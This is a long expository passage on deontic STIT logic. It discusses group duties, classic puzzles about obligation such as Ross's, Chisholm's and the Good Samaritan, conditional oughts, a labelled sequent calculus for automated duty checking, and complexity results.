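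Some plans don't coordinate the agents' choices. Suppose now that Angela and Bob will save the drowning person if both swim or both take the dinghy, but will fail if they split up. A plan that allows both options lets Angela swim while Bob takes the dinghy. Each does their part in a choice the plan allows, but the person drowns.

A plan avoids this if it is closed, meaning that if we take any two group choices in the plan and replace one member's part in the first with that member's part in the second, the result is also in the plan. Repeating this for one member at a time gives every combination of planned parts, so if all members do their parts, the group makes one of its optimal choices. Any plan with a single group choice is closed, including the plan to push both buttons.

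Single-moment models with ideal sets can represent closed plans. Each member's ideal set is the union of the cells that the plan allows that member. These sets meet the three usual conditions, and the worlds that are ideal for all members are exactly those where the group carries out the plan. A plan that isn't closed can't be represented this way. In Angela and Bob's case, the ideal sets would have to allow her to swim and allow him to take the dinghy, but not allow both together, which independence rules out.

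It is less clear why adopting a plan should create a duty. Tamminga and Hindriks assume that members who adopt a plan for a morally significant outcome have an obligation to contribute, and that everyone knows about the plan and believes the others will follow it. If Ann is sure that Ben will push, pushing is her best choice. But we can't model this confidence by deleting the worlds where someone departs from the plan. If we did so for both Ann and Ben, each would have only one choice left, and neither could violate the duty to push. We have to model their confidence in each other some other way, for instance through beliefs.

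*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) continues the research on agreements of this kind and cites four of Tamminga's papers on games and group duties.

### Can individual duties express a group's duty?

Ann and Ben's case shows that a group's duty doesn't imply the same duty for its members. The group's duty might still be equivalent to some longer statement about individuals. We can test this in a language with □ and, for each agent i, an operator [i] and a formula ⋆ᵢ, which means that i makes an optimal choice. This language can express individual duties, since ⊙[i]φ is equivalent to □(⋆ᵢ → φ). We want to know whether it can also express ⋆_G, which means that group G makes an optimal choice.

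It can't, as two tables show. In each cell, the left number is the value if Angela and Bob must do the same thing to save the person, and the right number is the value if every combination of their actions saves the person.

| | Bob swims | Bob takes the dinghy |
|---|---|---|
| **Angela swims** | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| **Angela takes the dinghy** | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Let the two models have the same worlds, cells and true atoms. In both models, each person's two choices are optimal, so ⋆_Angela and ⋆_Bob are true everywhere. The operators □ and [i] don't depend on values. By induction, every formula about individuals has the same truth value at corresponding worlds. But when Angela swims and Bob takes the dinghy, the pair's choice is optimal in the right-hand model and not in the left-hand one. So no formula about individuals is equivalent to ⋆_G. Formulas about individuals can't express group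 duties either, because in the left-hand model, but not in the right-hand one, the pair ought to see to it that they do the same thing.

For groups of two or more, a translation is impossible even if it only has to work under a certain condition, such as each person having just one optimal choice. This holds for every non-contradictory condition that the individual language can state. The proof assumes finitely many choices, values of 0 and 1 with at least one 1, and one world for each combination of choices.

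Take any world where the condition holds. Split every choice into two versions, one made with the left hand and one with the right, and let no atom record which hand a person uses. Now change the values in two ways:

- In one new model, the value is 0 whenever members of G use different hands.
- In the other, the value is 1 whenever they do.

All other values stay the same. In both models, the same individual choices are optimal as before, so every formula about individuals keeps its truth value. At a version of the original world where members of G use different hands, their group choice is not optimal in the first model, because it is always worth 0 and another group choice is sometimes worth 1. It is optimal in the second model, because it is always worth 1. The supposed translation has the same truth value in both models, so it must be wrong in one of them.

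This result applies to one language and leaves open a translation into a richer language that still describes only individuals. A group in these models is still just a set of people, and anyone who knows the members' options and the values of the worlds can calculate what the group ought to do. The individual duties alone don't contain enough information for this, because they specify which choices are optimal for each person but not how those choices combine.

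Tamminga and Hindriks nonetheless think their analysis supports collectivism, the view that group obligations don't reduce to individual ones. An individualist could reply that member obligations are obligations of individuals. Tamminga and Hindriks answer that a member obligation presupposes a group plan, and that the group's members can fulfil its duty without fulfilling their own. If Angela and Bob plan to swim but both take the dinghy, they fulfil the group's duty by saving the person, but each breaks the plan.

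## Which puzzles about obligation does the logic solve?

Deontic logicians test new systems on a small set of puzzles, most of which involve a single agent. Because ⊗_i is a normal operator with some extra conditions, it inherits many of the problems of standard deontic logic, though naming the agent removes some of them.

### A letter to post

If Ann ought to post a letter, does it follow that she ought to post it or burn it? The philosopher Alf Ross raised this question in the 1940s, and most people say it doesn't. Let i be Ann, p be "Ann posts the letter" and b be "Ann burns the letter", and suppose that she could also leave it in a drawer.

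| Ann's choice | p | p ∨ b | Ideal for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| posts it | true | true | yes |
| burns it | false | true | no |
| keeps it | false | false | no |

Since p is true at every ideal world, so is p ∨ b, and ⊗_i(p ∨ b) follows from ⊗_ip. Switching to deliberative obligation doesn't help, because Ann could keep the letter, so p ∨ b isn't settled either.

The usual defence is that the inference is harmless and its conclusion is true but misleading to say. A speaker who knows that Ann ought to post the letter has no reason to mention burning, and, as Pasotti (2015) points out in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, someone who hears "you ought to do this or that" will think the choice is free. The logic also never permits Ann to burn the letter. She can't both post and burn it, so she ought not to burn it (⊗_i¬b). It is still odd that if Ann burns the letter she fulfils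 the duty to post or burn it, and if she keeps it she fulfils neither that duty nor the duty to post it.

Rejecting the inference is harder than it looks:

1. The sentence p is logically equivalent to p ∧ (p ∨ b).
2. So a duty to see to p is a duty to see to p ∧ (p ∨ b).
3. A duty to see to two things includes a duty to see to each, so Ann ought to see to p ∨ b.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny either that equivalent sentences express the same duty or that a duty to do two things includes a duty to do each. The second principle fails in the non-normal logic from the discussion of "ought implies can", because Ann's list can contain the set of worlds where she posts the letter without containing any larger set. But the inference becomes valid again if we add van Berkel's rule that a duty extends to whatever fulfilling it settles.

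Another solution is to count φ as obligatory only if Ann sees to φ at exactly her ideal worlds. Ann also sees to p ∨ b by burning the letter, which isn't ideal, so p ∨ b is no longer obligatory. Pasotti considered a similar definition for a different puzzle and rejected it because it fails when an agent has several duties. Suppose Ann ought to post the letter and lock the door, and can do either without the other. At some worlds she posts the letter but leaves the door unlocked. Those worlds aren't ideal, so on this definition she has no duty to post the letter.

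Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, calls Ross's paradox "a problem for stit theory" and attaches duties to types of action instead of propositions. Posting a letter is a type, and Ann's posting this letter today is an instance, or token, of it. Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 system had already used variables for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking. STIT logic identifies an act with its result, so it cannot distinguish the act of posting from any other description true at the same worlds. A logic of types can make "post or burn" obligatory only if either act would be acceptable, which blocks Ross's inference. But it requires a second vocabulary, and some duties don't fit it well. For example, a duty to see to it that the door is shut doesn't prescribe any particular kind of act.

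The single-moment logic therefore doesn't solve Ross's paradox. The inference is acceptable, though, if we read ⊗_iφ as "Ann does her duty only if φ" rather than as an instruction to her.

### An apple or a pear

If a host tells Ann that she may take an apple or a pear, she will conclude that she may take the apple and that she may take the pear. Philosophers call this free choice permission. The operator ⊖_i doesn't support this inference, because ⊖_i(φ ∨ ψ) requires only one ideal world where φ or ψ is true. If Ann's only ideal choice is to take the apple, "Ann takes the apple or the pear" is permitted and "Ann takes the pear" is not.

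We can't repair this by adding ⊖_i(φ ∨ ψ) → ⊖_iψ as an axiom. If ⊖_iφ is true, then so is ⊖_i(φ ∨ ψ) for every ψ, so with this axiom one permission would make everything permitted. Every agent has at least one ideal world, and therefore at least one permission, so even contradictions would be permitted, although no world satisfies them.

A different operator is needed. Let ⋆_i be true at exactly i's ideal worlds, and call φ strongly permitted if every choice that guarantees φ is ideal:

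□([i]φ → ⋆_i)

A choice that guarantees φ also guarantees φ ∨ ψ, so if φ ∨ ψ is strongly permitted, then φ and ψ are each strongly permitted too, as Ann expected. According to *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024), van de Putte defined a form of free choice permission within deontic STIT logic in 2017.

But strong permission is too strong for ordinary use. Bentzen gives the example of killing somebody while eating a pear. If Ann could do that, at least one way of eating the pear is not ideal, so she has no strong permission to eat it. When people say "you may eat the pear", they mean that some normal ways of eating it are fine, and neither operator expresses that. The logic can define free choice permission, but its own operator ⊖_i is not a free choice permission.

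### Staying at home

Roderick Chisholm published the best-known puzzle in 1963. With Ann as the agent, it consists of four sentences:

- Ann ought to go and help her neighbours.
- It ought to be that if she goes, she tells them she is coming.
- If she doesn't go, she ought not to tell them she is coming.
- She doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The third expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because Ann violates another one. Let g be "Ann goes" and t "Ann tells them". A translation that follows Chisholm's wording closely is:

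1. ⊗_ig
2. ⊗_i(g → t)
3. ¬g → ⊗_i¬t
4. ¬g

Lines 1 and 2 imply ⊗_it, and lines 3 and 4 imply ⊗_i¬t. The translation is contradictory because Ann's ideal set isn't empty, so t would have to be both true and false at some world.

We could change line 2 to g → ⊗_it, so that it matches line 3. Now it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. It also doesn't work as a rule. Ann's instructions should hold whatever she does, so both conditionals should be settled:

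□(g → ⊗_it) and □(¬g → ⊗_i¬t)

Ann can go, so ⊗_it is true at some world. Duties are settled, so ⊗_it is true at every world. She can also stay, so by the same reasoning ⊗_i¬t is true at every world. This contradiction follows without the duty to go. It arises because no duty in a single-moment model can depend on what the agent is choosing at that moment.

The alternative is to change line 3 to ⊗_i(¬g → ¬t). The four lines are now consistent, but line 3 follows from line 1. Ann goes at every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if she doesn't go" is true there. For the same reason, ⊗_i(¬g → t) follows, so the logic does not distinguish good advice from bad advice about what to do if she stays at home. Pasotti suspects that the four sentences are less independent than philosophers usually claim. Even so, lines 1 and 2 imply ⊗_it, so Ann ought to tell her neighbours that she is on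 her way even if she stays at home.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the many proposed solutions into five kinds, including some that rely on agency and some that replace the conditional, and STIT logicians have tried both approaches.

### Conditions the agent can't prevent

The earliest detailed attempt to use agency is Bartha's (1993) *Conditional obligation, deontic paradoxes, and the logic of agency*. Adapting a definition by Alan Ross Anderson, Bartha says that an agent ought to see to φ if it is settled that, unless the agent deliberatively sees to φ, the agent does something wrong. If "i does something wrong" means that the world isn't ideal for i, these duties are the deliberative obligations, ⊗_iφ ∧ ◇¬φ, except that Bartha allows moments at which every choice is wrong, where everything is obligatory and nothing is permitted.

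Bartha asks when a plain duty follows from a conditional duty and a true condition. The condition must be a circumstance, meaning something the agent can't prevent. Suppose i ought to see to it that if β, then i sees to φ. If β is a circumstance and true, then i ought to see to φ.

1. Every cell of i contains a world where β is true. Otherwise i could prevent β by choosing a cell without one.
2. Take any ideal cell. The conditional β → [i]φ is true throughout it, so [i]φ is true at the β-world in that cell.
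3. Then φ is true throughout the cell. This holds for every ideal cell, so ⊗_iφ.

The rule works well for settled conditions. If it is raining and you have promised to bring an umbrella if it rains, you ought to bring one. The result is surprising when the condition is another person's simultaneous choice, which Bartha also counts as a circumstance. Suppose you ought to attend a meeting if your boss does, and you both decide at the same moment. By independence, each of your cells contains a world where the boss attends, so you ought to attend. Since duties are settled, you have this duty even at the worlds where the boss stays away. That is reasonable if you must decide without knowing what the boss will do, but it turns a conditional duty into an unconditional one.

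Ann can prevent "Ann doesn't go" by going, so it isn't a circumstance. The duty not to tell therefore doesn't follow from Chisholm's sentences, and there is no contradiction. Bartha also argues that contrary-to-duty obligations are no longer redundant, but this is true only in a limited sense. A deliberative obligation must be possible to break, so the duty to go doesn't by itself imply the duty to see to it that if Ann stays, she doesn't tell. The implication holds once we add that she could stay and tell. If she could also stay and say nothing, the duty to see to it that if she stays, she tells follows in the same way.

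Pasotti objects that Bartha "blocks the wrong detachment". If Ann stays, she ought not to say she is coming, but Bartha's logic implies that she ought to say it. Bartha accepts that duties distribute over implication, so the duty to go and the duty to tell if she goes together imply a duty to tell. Pasotti supports the objection with a model of two worlds, one where Ann goes and tells and one where she does neither. In that model, "if she goes, she tells" and "if she stays, she doesn't tell" are both settled, so neither is a duty under Bartha's definition. A model with all four combinations of going and telling avoids this problem and supports the same objection.

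Bartha recognised that settled duties were a weakness. If Ann can promise to call or not promise, it seems that she ought to call only at the worlds where she promises. The obvious remedy fails, which is to look only at the cell she has chosen and ask whether failing to see to φ would be wrong throughout that cell. If she sees to φ, she does so throughout the cell, so the cell contains no failure, the definition is trivially satisfied, and whatever Ann does would be what she ought to do.

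### The best of the remaining choices

Horty devoted a chapter of the 2001 book to conditional oughts. The idea is to set aside the worlds where the condition is false and apply dominance to the rest. We write ⊙[i](φ/ψ) for "under the condition ψ, i ought to see to φ". To evaluate it:

1. Keep only the choices that contain a ψ-world.
2. Compare these choices state by state, looking only at their ψ-worlds.
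3. The formula is true if every choice that comes out optimal guarantees φ.

This requires values again, since ideal sets don't rank the worlds outside them. Suppose the values are:

| | Ann tells | Ann doesn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes** | 3 | 2 |
| **Ann stays** | 0 | 1 |

Going and telling is Ann's only optimal choice, so ⊙[i]g is true. If we keep only the top row, telling is best, so ⊙[i](t/g) is true. In the bottom row, not telling is best, so ⊙[i](¬t/¬g) is true. The sentence ¬g is also true at both worlds in the bottom row, so all four of Chisholm's sentences hold there.

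None of the sentences is redundant. Swapping the two values in the bottom row makes only the instruction for staying false, and swapping the two in the top row makes only the instruction for going false. Adding 5 to both values in the bottom row makes only the duty to go false. The values don't affect whether Ann goes, which depends on the world.

The same method handles the "gentle murder" puzzle, in which a man ought not to murder his neighbour but, if he does, ought to do it gently. In standard deontic logic, if he commits the murder, it follows that he has a duty to murder gently, and so a duty to murder. Suppose instead that the values are 2 for no murder, 1 for a gentle one and 0 for a brutal one. Then he ought not to murder, and under the condition that he murders he ought to do it gently, but he has no duty to murder.

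The conditional ought doesn't give Ann a plain duty not to tell if she stays. In *Conditional Ought, a Game Theoretical Perspective* (Sun, 2011), a conditional duty under ψ implies a plain duty when combined with a duty to see to ψ, but not when combined only with the truth of ψ. So ⊙[i]t is true at all four worlds, including those where Ann stays, and ⊙[i]¬t is false at all of them. This can be defended on the grounds that Ann can still go at the moment of choice, so the best advice is to go and tell, and the conditional advice, if she is determined to stay, is to say nothing. A plain duty not to tell could arise only once she can no longer go, which requires a second moment. Turrini, Parent and colleagues similarly apply contrary-to-duty obligations to games, as guidance for decisions that are already less than ideal.

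The definition also needs care when other agents are involved. Sun found that Horty's version can leave an agent with no optimal choice. Let the columns be states, and let a dash mark a world where the condition is false:

| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **K₁** | 3 | 0 | – |
| **K₂** | – | 1 | 4 |
| **K₃** | 2 | – | 5 |

K₁ and K₂ both have a value only in S₂, where K₂ is better. K₃ is better than K₂ in S₃, and K₁ is better than K₃ in S₁. Under Horty's definition, a comparison with an empty set is satisfied, so each choice is strongly dominated by another. Sun counts such comparisons as failures, so no choice dominates another and all three are optimal.

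Even after this repair, a conditional ought differs from a duty to make a conditional true. In Sun's example, Lucy and Lily each show one side of a coin, and Lucy wins a dollar if the sides match. Given that Lily shows heads, Lucy ought to show heads. But Lucy has no duty to see to it that if Lily shows heads, Lucy does too, because she doesn't know what Lily will do and is permitted to show either side.

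Conditional oughts are also bad advice when the condition depends on the choice. In the earlier student example, slacking was better than studying whether the student passed or failed. The student therefore ought to slack under either condition, although there is still no unconditional duty to slack. But nobody should follow the advice "if you are going to pass, slack". Horty's conditional ought solves Chisholm's puzzle as a problem of consistency and independence, but leaves open how useful it is as guidance.

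### Where it helps to name the agent

The agentive operator does better with puzzles that come from leaving the agent out. In the earlier example of Ben's visit to Ann, let v be "Ben visits Ann". Then ⊗_Ben v and ⊗_Ann v are different formulas. If Ben can stay away whatever Ann does, Ann can't have a duty to see to it that he visits, though Ben can.

The same holds for violations. When the cyclists collide because Jade kept right, Lyon and van Berkel's formula for a violated obligation is true of Jade and false of Kai. Bartha indexes wrongdoing to agents for this reason, so the definition concerns whether a particular agent does wrong rather than whether wrongdoing occurs somewhere.

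The logic can also distinguish a duty to see to something from a duty not to prevent it. Suppose Ann can shut the office door, leave it to the wind, or wedge it open, and let p be "the door will be shut a minute from now".

| World | Ann's choice | p |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | shuts the door | true |
| w2 | leaves it, and the wind blows | true |
| w3 | leaves it, and the air stays still | false |
| w4 | wedges it open | false |

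If shutting the door is Ann's job, her ideal set is {w1}, and ⊗_Ann p is true. If she is merely forbidden to keep it open, her ideal set is {w1, w2, w3}. Then ⊗_Ann p is false, but ⊗_Ann ¬[Ann]¬p is true, because w4 is the only world where she sees to it that the door stays open. At w3 the door is open, but Ann has done nothing wrong.

Bartha considered defining duty as the weaker notion but rejected this because nobody ever deliberatively sees to a tautology, so everyone would automatically have a duty to see to every contradiction. Pasotti thinks both notions are useful. With [i] in the language, we don't need to choose between them, because each has its own formula.

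Bartha's treatment also solves the Good Samaritan puzzle. Arthur ought to bandage a man whom he will murder a week from now. Bandaging the man he will murder seems to imply murdering him, which would mean that Arthur ought to murder him. The monotonicity axiom would support this inference only if it were settled that every choice that guarantees the bandaging also guarantees the murder. That isn't settled, because the moment contains a world where Arthur bandages the man today and spares him next week. If the bandages were poisoned, the murder would follow from the bandaging, but then it would be doubtful that Arthur ought to apply them.

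## Can a computer work out an agent's duties?

A computer can decide whether any formula of deontic STIT logic is valid. Murakami's procedure, mentioned earlier, does this with two separate searches, but neither is guided by the formula. Lyon and van Berkel devised a single search that starts from the formula and ends with a proof or a countermodel. A person can then check the result and see why the formula is or isn't valid.

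### Sequents with labels

The search uses a sequent calculus, a kind of proof system that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. It consists mostly of rules, whereas the systems in earlier sections consist mostly of axioms. In this version, a sequent has statements about choice cells and ideal sets to the left of an arrow and labelled formulas to the right:

R_i wu, I_i w ⇒ u : p, w : q

The labels w and u stand for worlds. R_i wu means that u is in agent i's choice cell at w, I_i w means that w is ideal for i, and u : p means that p is true at u. The sequent means that if everything on the left holds, at least one formula on the right is true at its world. It is valid if this holds in every model, whichever worlds the labels stand for. A formula φ is valid when the sequent ⇒ w : φ is valid.

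Before the search starts, we rewrite the formula so that ¬ stands only in front of atoms. For example, φ → ψ becomes ¬φ ∨ ψ, ¬⊗_iφ becomes ⊖_i¬φ, and ¬[i]φ becomes ⟨i⟩¬φ, where ⟨i⟩ means "somewhere in the cell that agent i has chosen".

Each rule derives a sequent below a line from one or more sequents above it. The search applies the rules from the bottom up, which amounts to trying to refute the bottom sequent by describing a model where everything on its left is true and everything on its right is false. Each step adds something that such a model must contain.

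| To make this false at w | The search adds |
|---|---|
| φ ∨ ψ | w : φ and w : ψ on the right |
| φ ∧ ψ | w : φ on the right in one branch, w : ψ in another |
| □φ | u : φ on the right, for a new label u |
| ◇φ | u : φ on the right, for any label u already in use |
| [i]φ | R_i wu on the left and u : φ on the right, for a new label u |
| ⟨i⟩φ | u : φ on the right, for any u with R_i wu on the left |
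| ⊗_iφ | I_i u on the left and u : φ on the right, for a new label u |
| ⊖_iφ | u : φ on the right, for any u with I_i u on the left |

These rules restate the truth clauses. If [i]φ is false at w, then φ is false at some world in i's cell. We must give that world a new label, u, so that we don't assume anything else about it. If ⟨i⟩φ is false at w, then φ is false at every world in the cell, so the rule applies to every label we know to be in the cell.

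A branch closes when w : p and w : ¬p are both on the right, because no model makes both false. If every branch closes, the original formula can't be refuted, and the steps form a proof when read from the top down.

The conditions on models also become rules, which add statements to the left:

- **Choice cells.** Add R_i ww for any label w. If R_i wu and R_i wv are on the left, add R_i uv. Together these make R_i an equivalence relation.
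- **Independence.** For any labels w₁, …, wₙ, add R₁w₁u, …, Rₙwₙu with a new label u. This is a world where each agent i makes the same choice as at wᵢ.
- **Non-empty ideal sets.** Add I_i u with a new label u.
- **Whole cells.** If I_i w and R_i wu are on the left, add I_i u.
- **Limited choice (optional).** With a limit of k choices, take any k + 1 labels and try each pair in a separate branch as the two that share a cell. This makes k(k + 1)/2 branches.

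The condition that ideal worlds belong to the moment needs no separate rule, because every label stands for a world of the moment.

### A proof that "ought" implies "can"

Lyon and van Berkel illustrate the calculus with ⊗_ip → ◇[i]p, which says that agents can see to whatever they ought to see to. Rewritten, it is ⊖_i¬p ∨ ◇[i]p. The search tries to make it false at a world x:

| Step | Added | In plain words |
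|---|---|---|
| 1 | x : ⊖_i¬p and x : ◇[i]p on the right | Suppose i ought to see to p but has no choice that guarantees it. |
| 2 | I_i z on the left | Some world z is ideal for i. |
| 3 | z : [i]p on the right | Since i has no choice that guarantees p, i does not see to p at z. |
| 4 | R_i zu on the left, u : p on the right | So i's cell at z contains a world u where p is false. |
| 5 | I_i u on the left | Ideal sets consist of whole cells, so u is ideal too. |
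| 6 | u : ¬p on the right | Since i ought to see to p, p is true at every ideal world, including u. |
| 7 | nothing: the branch closes | p can't be both true and false at u. |

There is only one branch, so the formula is valid. No step uses independence, so the principle would hold even if agents could block each other's choices.

Lyon proved that the calculus derives all the valid formulas and no others. Two further results in the thesis make the calculus suitable for a computer. First, every formula provable with the cut rule is also provable without it. Cut lets a proof use a lemma that doesn't appear in its conclusion, and a computer would have to guess that lemma. Proofs without cut contain only parts of the formula they prove. Second, every rule is reversible, meaning that if the sequent below the line is provable, so are those above it. The computer can therefore apply the rules in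 any order and never has to undo a step.

### Searches that never end

If the search reaches an open branch to which no rule can add anything, that branch describes a countermodel. The labels are the worlds, and the left side gives the choice cells and ideal sets. An atom p is true at w if w : ¬p is on the right, and false otherwise.

Without further precautions, however, the search can run for ever. Lyon and van Berkel's example is ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, where each agent has at most two choices. To refute it, we need a model where agent 1 can't guarantee p and agent 2 can't guarantee q. So for every world, p must be false somewhere in agent 1's cell and q must be false somewhere in agent 2's cell. Starting from w, the search can go as follows:

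1. It adds u₀ to agent 1's cell at w, with p false, and u₁ to agent 2's cell at w, with q false.
2. At u₀, agent 2's cell still needs a world where q is false, so the search adds u₂.
3. Agent 1 has at most two cells, so two of u₀, u₁ and u₂ must share one. In one branch, these are u₀ and u₁. Agent 1's cell at u₂ still needs a world where p is false, so the search adds u₃.
4. Agent 2 also has at most two cells. In one branch, u₁ and u₂ share one, and agent 2's cell at u₃ still needs a world where q is false. The search adds u₄.

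The same pattern then repeats forever. Yet a model with just one world, where p and q are both false, refutes the formula. The search misses this model because whenever it needs a world where p or q is false, it adds a new one instead of using an existing one.

Lyon and van Berkel fix this by recording which label produced which. In the example, u₀ produced u₂, and u₂ produced u₃. The search blocks a label if one of its ancestors, other than the starting label, has the same formulas on the right and is ideal for the same agents. It adds no new worlds to the cells of a blocked label. Here u₃ and u₀ both have the formulas p, [1]p and [2]q, and we can ignore ideal sets because the formula contains no duties. The search therefore blocks u₃ and never adds u₄. The countermodel leaves out u₃ and puts u₂ in agent 1's cell at u₀ instead. This gives u₂ the required world, since p is false at u₀.

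With blocking, the search always ends. Every formula at a label is part of the original formula, so only finitely many sets of formulas are possible, and any long enough line of descent must repeat one.

Independence could cause a different endless search, because every new world creates new combinations of worlds. But the search can skip any combination that includes a world added by the independence rule, because such a world always lies in cells that earlier worlds already represent.

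*Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) gave the first search of this kind that terminates, for a single agent without duties. Lyon's thesis announced search algorithms for deontic STIT in 2021, and the 2024 article presents its blocking mechanism as new. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the procedure that Negri and Pavlović published in 2020 for STIT without duties also fails on their example. They conjecture that a modified form of blocking would fix it.

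### Does Yara have to walk?

Lyon and van Berkel apply the search to three tasks, using a story in which Yara has promised to return a borrowed hammer to Kai before noon. Let n be "Yara gets to Kai's before noon" and f be "Yara goes on foot". Kai lives around the corner, so if she walks, she will arrive in time. She can also choose not to walk, and she can choose not to arrive in time.

The first task is duty checking, which asks whether the agent has a particular duty, given a knowledge base of known duties and facts. To find out whether Yara ought to walk, we test whether this formula is valid:

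(⊗_yn ∧ ◇[y]¬n ∧ ◇[y]f ∧ □(f → n)) → ⊗_yf

The formula doesn't need to mention that Yara can arrive in time, because this follows from her duty to do so. It also follows that she can choose not to walk, because any choice that guarantees she is late also guarantees that she hasn't walked.

The search fails to find a proof and produces a countermodel with four worlds, each in a separate choice cell:

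| World | Yara walks (f) | Yara arrives in time (n) | Ideal for Yara |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | no | either | no |
| u | no | no | no |
| v | yes | yes | no |
| z | no | yes | yes |

The search started at world w. It added u because Yara can be late, v because she can walk, and z because, if she has no duty to walk, there is an ideal world where she doesn't walk. At z she arrives in time some other way, perhaps by bus, so the promise doesn't oblige her to walk.

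The only ideal world in this countermodel is z, so in this model Yara ought *not* to walk, although nothing in the story suggests that. A countermodel only has to make the premises true and the conclusion false, and it need not do so in the most natural way. If v were ideal too, the model would still refute the formula, and Yara would be free to walk or take the bus. The countermodel is also larger than necessary, since the other three worlds still refute the formula without w.

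The answer changes if walking is her only way of arriving in time, which we can write as □(n → f). The formula (⊗_yn ∧ □(n → f)) → ⊗_yf is valid, and the search proves it:

1. Suppose Yara has no duty to walk. Then she doesn't walk at some ideal world u.
2. She ought to arrive in time, so n is true at u.
3. Since n → f is settled, f is true at u, which contradicts step 1.

### Does driving break the promise?

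Compliance checking determines whether a choice the agent is considering would violate a duty. Lyon and van Berkel check whether the knowledge base implies a duty not to make that choice. If it does not, the choice complies. Checking only that the choice is logically consistent with the agent's duties would miss violations, because people can violate duties. For example, the cyclist Jade ought to keep left, but she can keep right without logical contradiction.

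Suppose Yara can walk or drive. To find out whether driving complies with her promise, we test this formula:

(⊗_yn ∧ ◇[y]f ∧ ◇[y]car) → ⊗_y¬car

The duty not to drive doesn't follow from the premises, so driving complies. But the premises don't specify whether she would arrive in time by car. If the road is closed and driving would make her late, we can add □(car → ¬n). The duty not to drive then follows, and driving no longer complies. Without that premise, driving passes the test even if the road is closed. Stealing a bicycle would pass too, unless the knowledge base contains something that forbids it.

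A positive result means only that nothing in the knowledge base rules the action out, though Lyon and van Berkel take it to mean that the action is permissible. A more cautious program could also test whether the knowledge base implies that Yara may drive, ⊖_y[y]car. Here it implies neither this permission nor a prohibition, so the program should report that the question is undecided.

The test can also miss a prohibition in the knowledge base. In an earlier example, Ann may leave the office door to the wind but mustn't wedge it open. If p means "the door will be shut a minute from now", her duty is ⊗_Ann¬[Ann]¬p. When she considers wedging the door open, [Ann]¬p, the test checks whether she ought to see to it that the door is shut, ⊗_Ann p. She has no such duty, so wedging it open passes the test, even though it violates her actual duty. We can correct this by testing for ⊗_i¬[i]φ instead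 of ⊗_i¬φ. The corrected test still detects every violation that the original does, because ⊗_i¬φ implies ⊗_i¬[i]φ.

### Two promises before noon

Joint fulfilment checking asks whether an agent can fulfil all of his or her duties in the circumstances. Yara has also promised to pick up a package for Lisa, and the post office closes at noon. Let p now be "the package is picked up". Yara can keep either promise but not both, so □([y]p → ¬[y]n) is true. The search proves that these facts and duties contradict each other:

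1. Some world v is ideal for Yara, and her whole cell at v is ideal.
2. Because of her two duties, n and p are both true throughout this cell.
3. So [y]n and [y]p are both true at v, which contradicts the fact that she can't keep both promises.

As with the earlier dilemma about attending a party, no model can represent Yara's situation as described, so the conflict makes the knowledge base inconsistent. Yara can learn from the inconsistency that something is wrong, but not which promise to break.

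It is best to check consistency before running the other checks, because an inconsistent knowledge base implies every formula. Duty checking would then find, for example, that Yara ought to throw the hammer in a river, and compliance checking would reject everything she could do.

All three tasks reduce to testing whether a formula is valid. They differ only in the formula tested and in what the result means for the agent.

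### How hard is the problem?

A formula is valid if its negation is not satisfiable, so complexity theorists usually study how hard it is to decide satisfiability. For basic STIT, without duties, Balbiani and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on the number of agents.

With one agent, satisfiability is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. The single-agent problem is in NP because every satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most quadratic in the formula's length.

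With two or more agents, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is defined like NP, but with exponential time instead of polynomial time. No algorithm can solve all cases of a NEXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time. Balbiani and colleagues showed that it is enough to consider models with up to 2^m worlds, where m is the formula's length. For a formula of length 100, this limit is more than 10³⁰ worlds. The results are the same for the deliberative stit.

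Lyon and van Berkel prove that their search always ends but don't analyse how long it takes. A short argument nonetheless shows that adding duties leaves these results unchanged if there is no limit on choices. For each agent i, let dᵢ be a new atom that means "this world is ideal for i". Replace ⊗_iφ by □(dᵢ → φ) throughout the formula and add two conditions:

- ◇dᵢ, so that there is an ideal world;
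- □(dᵢ → [i]dᵢ), so that the ideal worlds form whole cells.

The new formula is satisfiable in basic STIT exactly when the original is satisfiable in the deontic logic, and it is not much longer, so adding duties does not make satisfiability harder to decide. It does not make it easier either, because the deontic logic includes every formula of basic STIT.

A fixed limit on choices makes the problem much easier. Suppose Jade can only keep left or keep right, and new atoms record which she does. Then [Jade]φ is equivalent to a formula that uses only □: either she keeps left and φ is true at every world where she keeps left, or she keeps right and φ is true at every world where she keeps right. We can replace every stit operator this way, with new atoms as abbreviations to keep the formula short. Independence becomes a fixed list of conditions, one for each combination of choices. The result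 is an S5 formula, and S5 satisfiability is NP-complete. So the problem with duties is also NP-complete for any fixed number of agents and any fixed limit on choices.

### Groups

The problem becomes undecidable if there are at least three agents and the language has an operator [G] for every set of agents G. Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved this using S5³, the product logic with three coordinates, whose satisfiability problem was already known to be undecidable. If the coordinates are the choices of three agents, an operator that varies only agent 1's choice expresses what agents 2 and 3 together see to. Group STIT can therefore express everything in S5³, so no algorithm decides whether its formulas are satisfiable. For three or more agents, no finite list of axioms, combined with the usual rules, yields all the valid formulas of group STIT.

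Operators for individuals avoid this result because they instead keep one agent's choice fixed and vary everyone else's. With two agents, keeping one choice fixed is the same as varying the other, which is why two-agent STIT is a product logic. This equivalence fails with three agents, and STIT for individuals remains decidable.

The problem can be undecidable even when formulas are simple. In *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, Schwarzentruber and Semmling (2014) showed this for more than three agents, using formulas where ◇ can apply to statements about what groups see to but operators are never nested more deeply than that. They also found that restricting where negation can occur makes the problem NP-complete for any fixed number of agents, and suggested using existing programs for propositional satisfiability in such cases.

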